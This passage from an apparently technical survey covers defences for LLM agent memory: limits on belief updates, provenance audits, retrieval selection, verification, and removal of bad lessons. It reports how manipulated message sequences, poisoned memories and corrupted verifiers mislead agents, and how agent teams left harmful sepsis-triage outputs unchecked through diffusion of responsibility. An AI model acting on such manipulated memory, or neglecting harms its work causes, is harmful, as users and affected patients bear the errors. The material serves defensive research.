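where $Q$ is the quality of the evidence, $u$ is the uncertainty about the claim, $r$ measures signs of manipulation such as urgency or unsupported repetition, and $\eta$ sets the scale.

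With $\eta = 1$ and $u = 0.2$, good evidence with no sign of manipulation ($Q = 0.9$, $r = 0$) can move the belief by up to 0.72, while weak evidence delivered with pressure ($Q = 0.2$, $r = 0.5$) can move it by at most 0.08. Ten such weak messages could still move it by 0.8 in total, so the system also compares the total change with all the evidence so far. Greater uncertainty lowers the limit, which is odd because new evidence should usually move an uncertain belief more than a settled one.

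An audit of these records could show which message changed a belief, whether several supporters relied on one source, and whether many small changes had gone beyond the evidence. Li and colleagues tested this on a GPT-4o-mini agent over four rounds of messages. Some sequences repeated a claim from one source or slowly changed what a trusted source had said, and others contained legitimate corrections.

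| Method | Unsafe changes accepted (of 240) | Legitimate changes blocked (of 219) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 74 | 0 |
| List of trusted sources | 24 | 0 |
| Classifier using provenance | 20 | 10 |
| Full system | 0 | 0 |
| Full system without source tracing and running totals | 74 | 0 |

A perfect score in both columns is impressive, but the attacks were the kinds that source tracing and running totals should catch. The full system did less well on 1,013 deceptive requests that included images. It let through unsafe responses to 8.2% of them and blocked 2.5% of harmless requests. A model making a simple yes-or-no judgment let through only 3.7% but blocked 25.1% of harmless requests. If the two kinds of error were equally bad, this stricter check would be better only when more than about 83% of requests were deceptive.

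Li and colleagues have not tested the system in a live team of agents, or with forged provenance, corrupted source registries or long histories. Provenance also can't catch a mistake that independent sources share, as the experiments on shared stores showed.

### Selection at retrieval

A sound lesson can still be wrong for the task at hand, so some systems decide again at retrieval whether to use it. Scores based on past outcomes can guide this decision. Liu and colleagues trained a small model to predict whether the agent would succeed with and without the retrieved memories. The program includes the memories only if the predicted gain exceeds a penalty for their length.

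Liu and colleagues ran every test question with and without memory, so they could measure both the errors a selector prevented and the benefits of memory it lost. On 489 HotpotQA questions, memory turned 73 failures into successes and 32 successes into failures. The agent succeeded on 24.9% of questions without memory and 33.3% when it always used memory. A selector that always chose correctly whether to use memory would have reached 39.9%. The trained selector reached 32.9%, because it prevented some failures but lost slightly more successes than it gained compared with always using memory. It also reduced the agent's input tokens by 18%.

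Selection helped more when the memory did harm. On the conversation questions, merging and reorganising SEDM's lessons produced a memory that lowered success from 53.4% to 51.8%. With the selector, success rose to 54.6%, though these differences are only a few questions. An untrained model that reasoned about whether to use memory used it too rarely, on 9% of the HotpotQA questions. Its success was 26.2%, so most of the benefit was lost.

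Training the selector required running each of 2,962 questions twice. The selector learned from memories that contained verified answers, so the HotpotQA test measures how well it avoids irrelevant memories, but not how well it detects false ones.

### Verification before action

Whether an agent should check a memory also depends on what it is about to do. Suppose a memory about a company's refund policy is 90% likely to be right, and a reliable check costs $20. If a mistake in an internal draft would cost $5, the expected loss is 50 cents, so the check isn't worth it. If the agent is about to issue refunds and a mistake would cost $5,000, the expected loss is $500, so it should check. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) develops this idea and adds that a check has no value if its result can't change what the agent does.

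*Always-On Agents* found that existing systems rarely have a separate step to validate a memory after storing it and before using it. An agent may therefore act on a record even after someone has withdrawn the permission it depended on.

Jamshidi's study gives some evidence on verification, although its verifier checked factual claims between rounds of discussion rather than before actions. When the system was under attack and had no defence, 11.8% of claims were false. This share fell to 9.7% when agents gave less weight to unreliable peers, 10.4% when the program isolated unreliable agents, and 8.9% with verification. Using all three reduced it to 7.2%, although another table in the paper gives 8.1%. Verification alone increased token use by 18%.

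The benefit depends on the verifier's accuracy, and agents that trust an inaccurate verifier can do worse than agents with none. When Jamshidi randomly altered 20% of the verifier's verdicts, the share of false claims under the full defence rose to 10.1%. With 30% altered, the share was 11.9%, about the same as with no defence, and with 40% altered it was 14.2%.

### Removal after failure

Some bad lessons will pass every earlier check, so a store also needs a way to remove them. FGSE records when a stored lesson fails to have its expected effect, and stops retrieving it after too many failures. Without this monitoring, the success rate fell from 39.8% to 39.0% on WebArena and from 78.8% to 77.2% on AppWorld's simulated apps. These were the smallest losses from removing any part of the method, probably because the earlier tests had already rejected most bad lessons. Removing bad lessons should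 matter more in a store that tests them less beforehand.

SEDM also cuts the weight of any lesson that agents haven't used for 27 days or more by about 90% at each review, and eventually deletes it. This clears out old advice, but it would also delete a good lesson about a task that comes up once a year. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* recommends that stores be able to quarantine or replace a memory. A quarantined memory can be restored if removing it was a mistake. Removing one bad record may not be enough, because lessons derived from it can remain.

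A program can also exclude the agent that makes the mistakes. Jamshidi varied the rate of false claims at which the program isolated an agent from a team of six.

| Permitted rate of false claims (%) | Agents isolated on average | False claims (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.92 | 6.1 | 84.1 |
| 20 | 1.21 | 7.2 | 86.7 |
| 30 | 0.66 | 8.9 | 85.4 |
| 40 | 0.31 | 10.4 | 83.9 |

The strictest limit gave the fewest false claims but not the highest accuracy, presumably because the isolated agents also had right answers to contribute.

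### Who is responsible for checking

A check does nothing if every agent assumes another will run it. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied this problem in teams of nine agents, in which a manager divided up the work and eight coders each wrote one part. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and the other was to build a news recommender. Each task set a safety goal and a business goal that couldn't both be met, such as catching at least 95% of sepsis cases while spending at most $1,000 per patient.

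The experiments covered five Claude models, with a median of about 30 runs for each arrangement. On the sepsis task, teams running on Mythos Preview, the most capable model, caught a share of cases about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent on the same model did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On the recommender task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so a model's capability didn't predict how safely its teams would behave.

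The next table shows how much each change improved the safety score over the basic team, in percentage points averaged across models. The score is the share of sepsis cases caught, or the share of recommended articles that aren't misinformation. The safety lead is a coder with authority to fix any part of the system, and the safety document is a specification that the manager writes and shares with everyone.

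| Change | Sepsis | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent in place of the team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

Combining the lead and the document worked most reliably, while each had uneven results alone. Group chat was also inconsistent. On the sepsis task, it raised Mythos Preview's score by 54 points but lowered Opus 4.6's by 3. Reviews by other agents didn't reliably help either, even when the researchers told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system.

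Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which agents that would prevent a harm when working alone fail to do so in a team. They used a model to check the logs for whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harmful results and tried to fix them. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the gap from 24.1 points to 3.9, or by 84%. On the recommender task, the same adjustment reduced the gap by only 16%, which was not statistically significant.

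The researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them, so the 84% figure does not prove cause. The model that read the logs also had each run's outcome. It had to support each judgment with a quotation, but the outcome may still have influenced what it searched for.

The safety lead seems to have worked mainly by getting agents to test the whole program and fix the problems they found. The document hardly changed how often they did this. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made each coder's decisions more cautious. If so, it is an example of a message that improves the decisions of every agent that reads it. Caution has a drawback here because the two goals conflict by design. Catching more sepsis cases generally means spending more on treatment, and teams with both a lead and a document caught more cases than single agents did.
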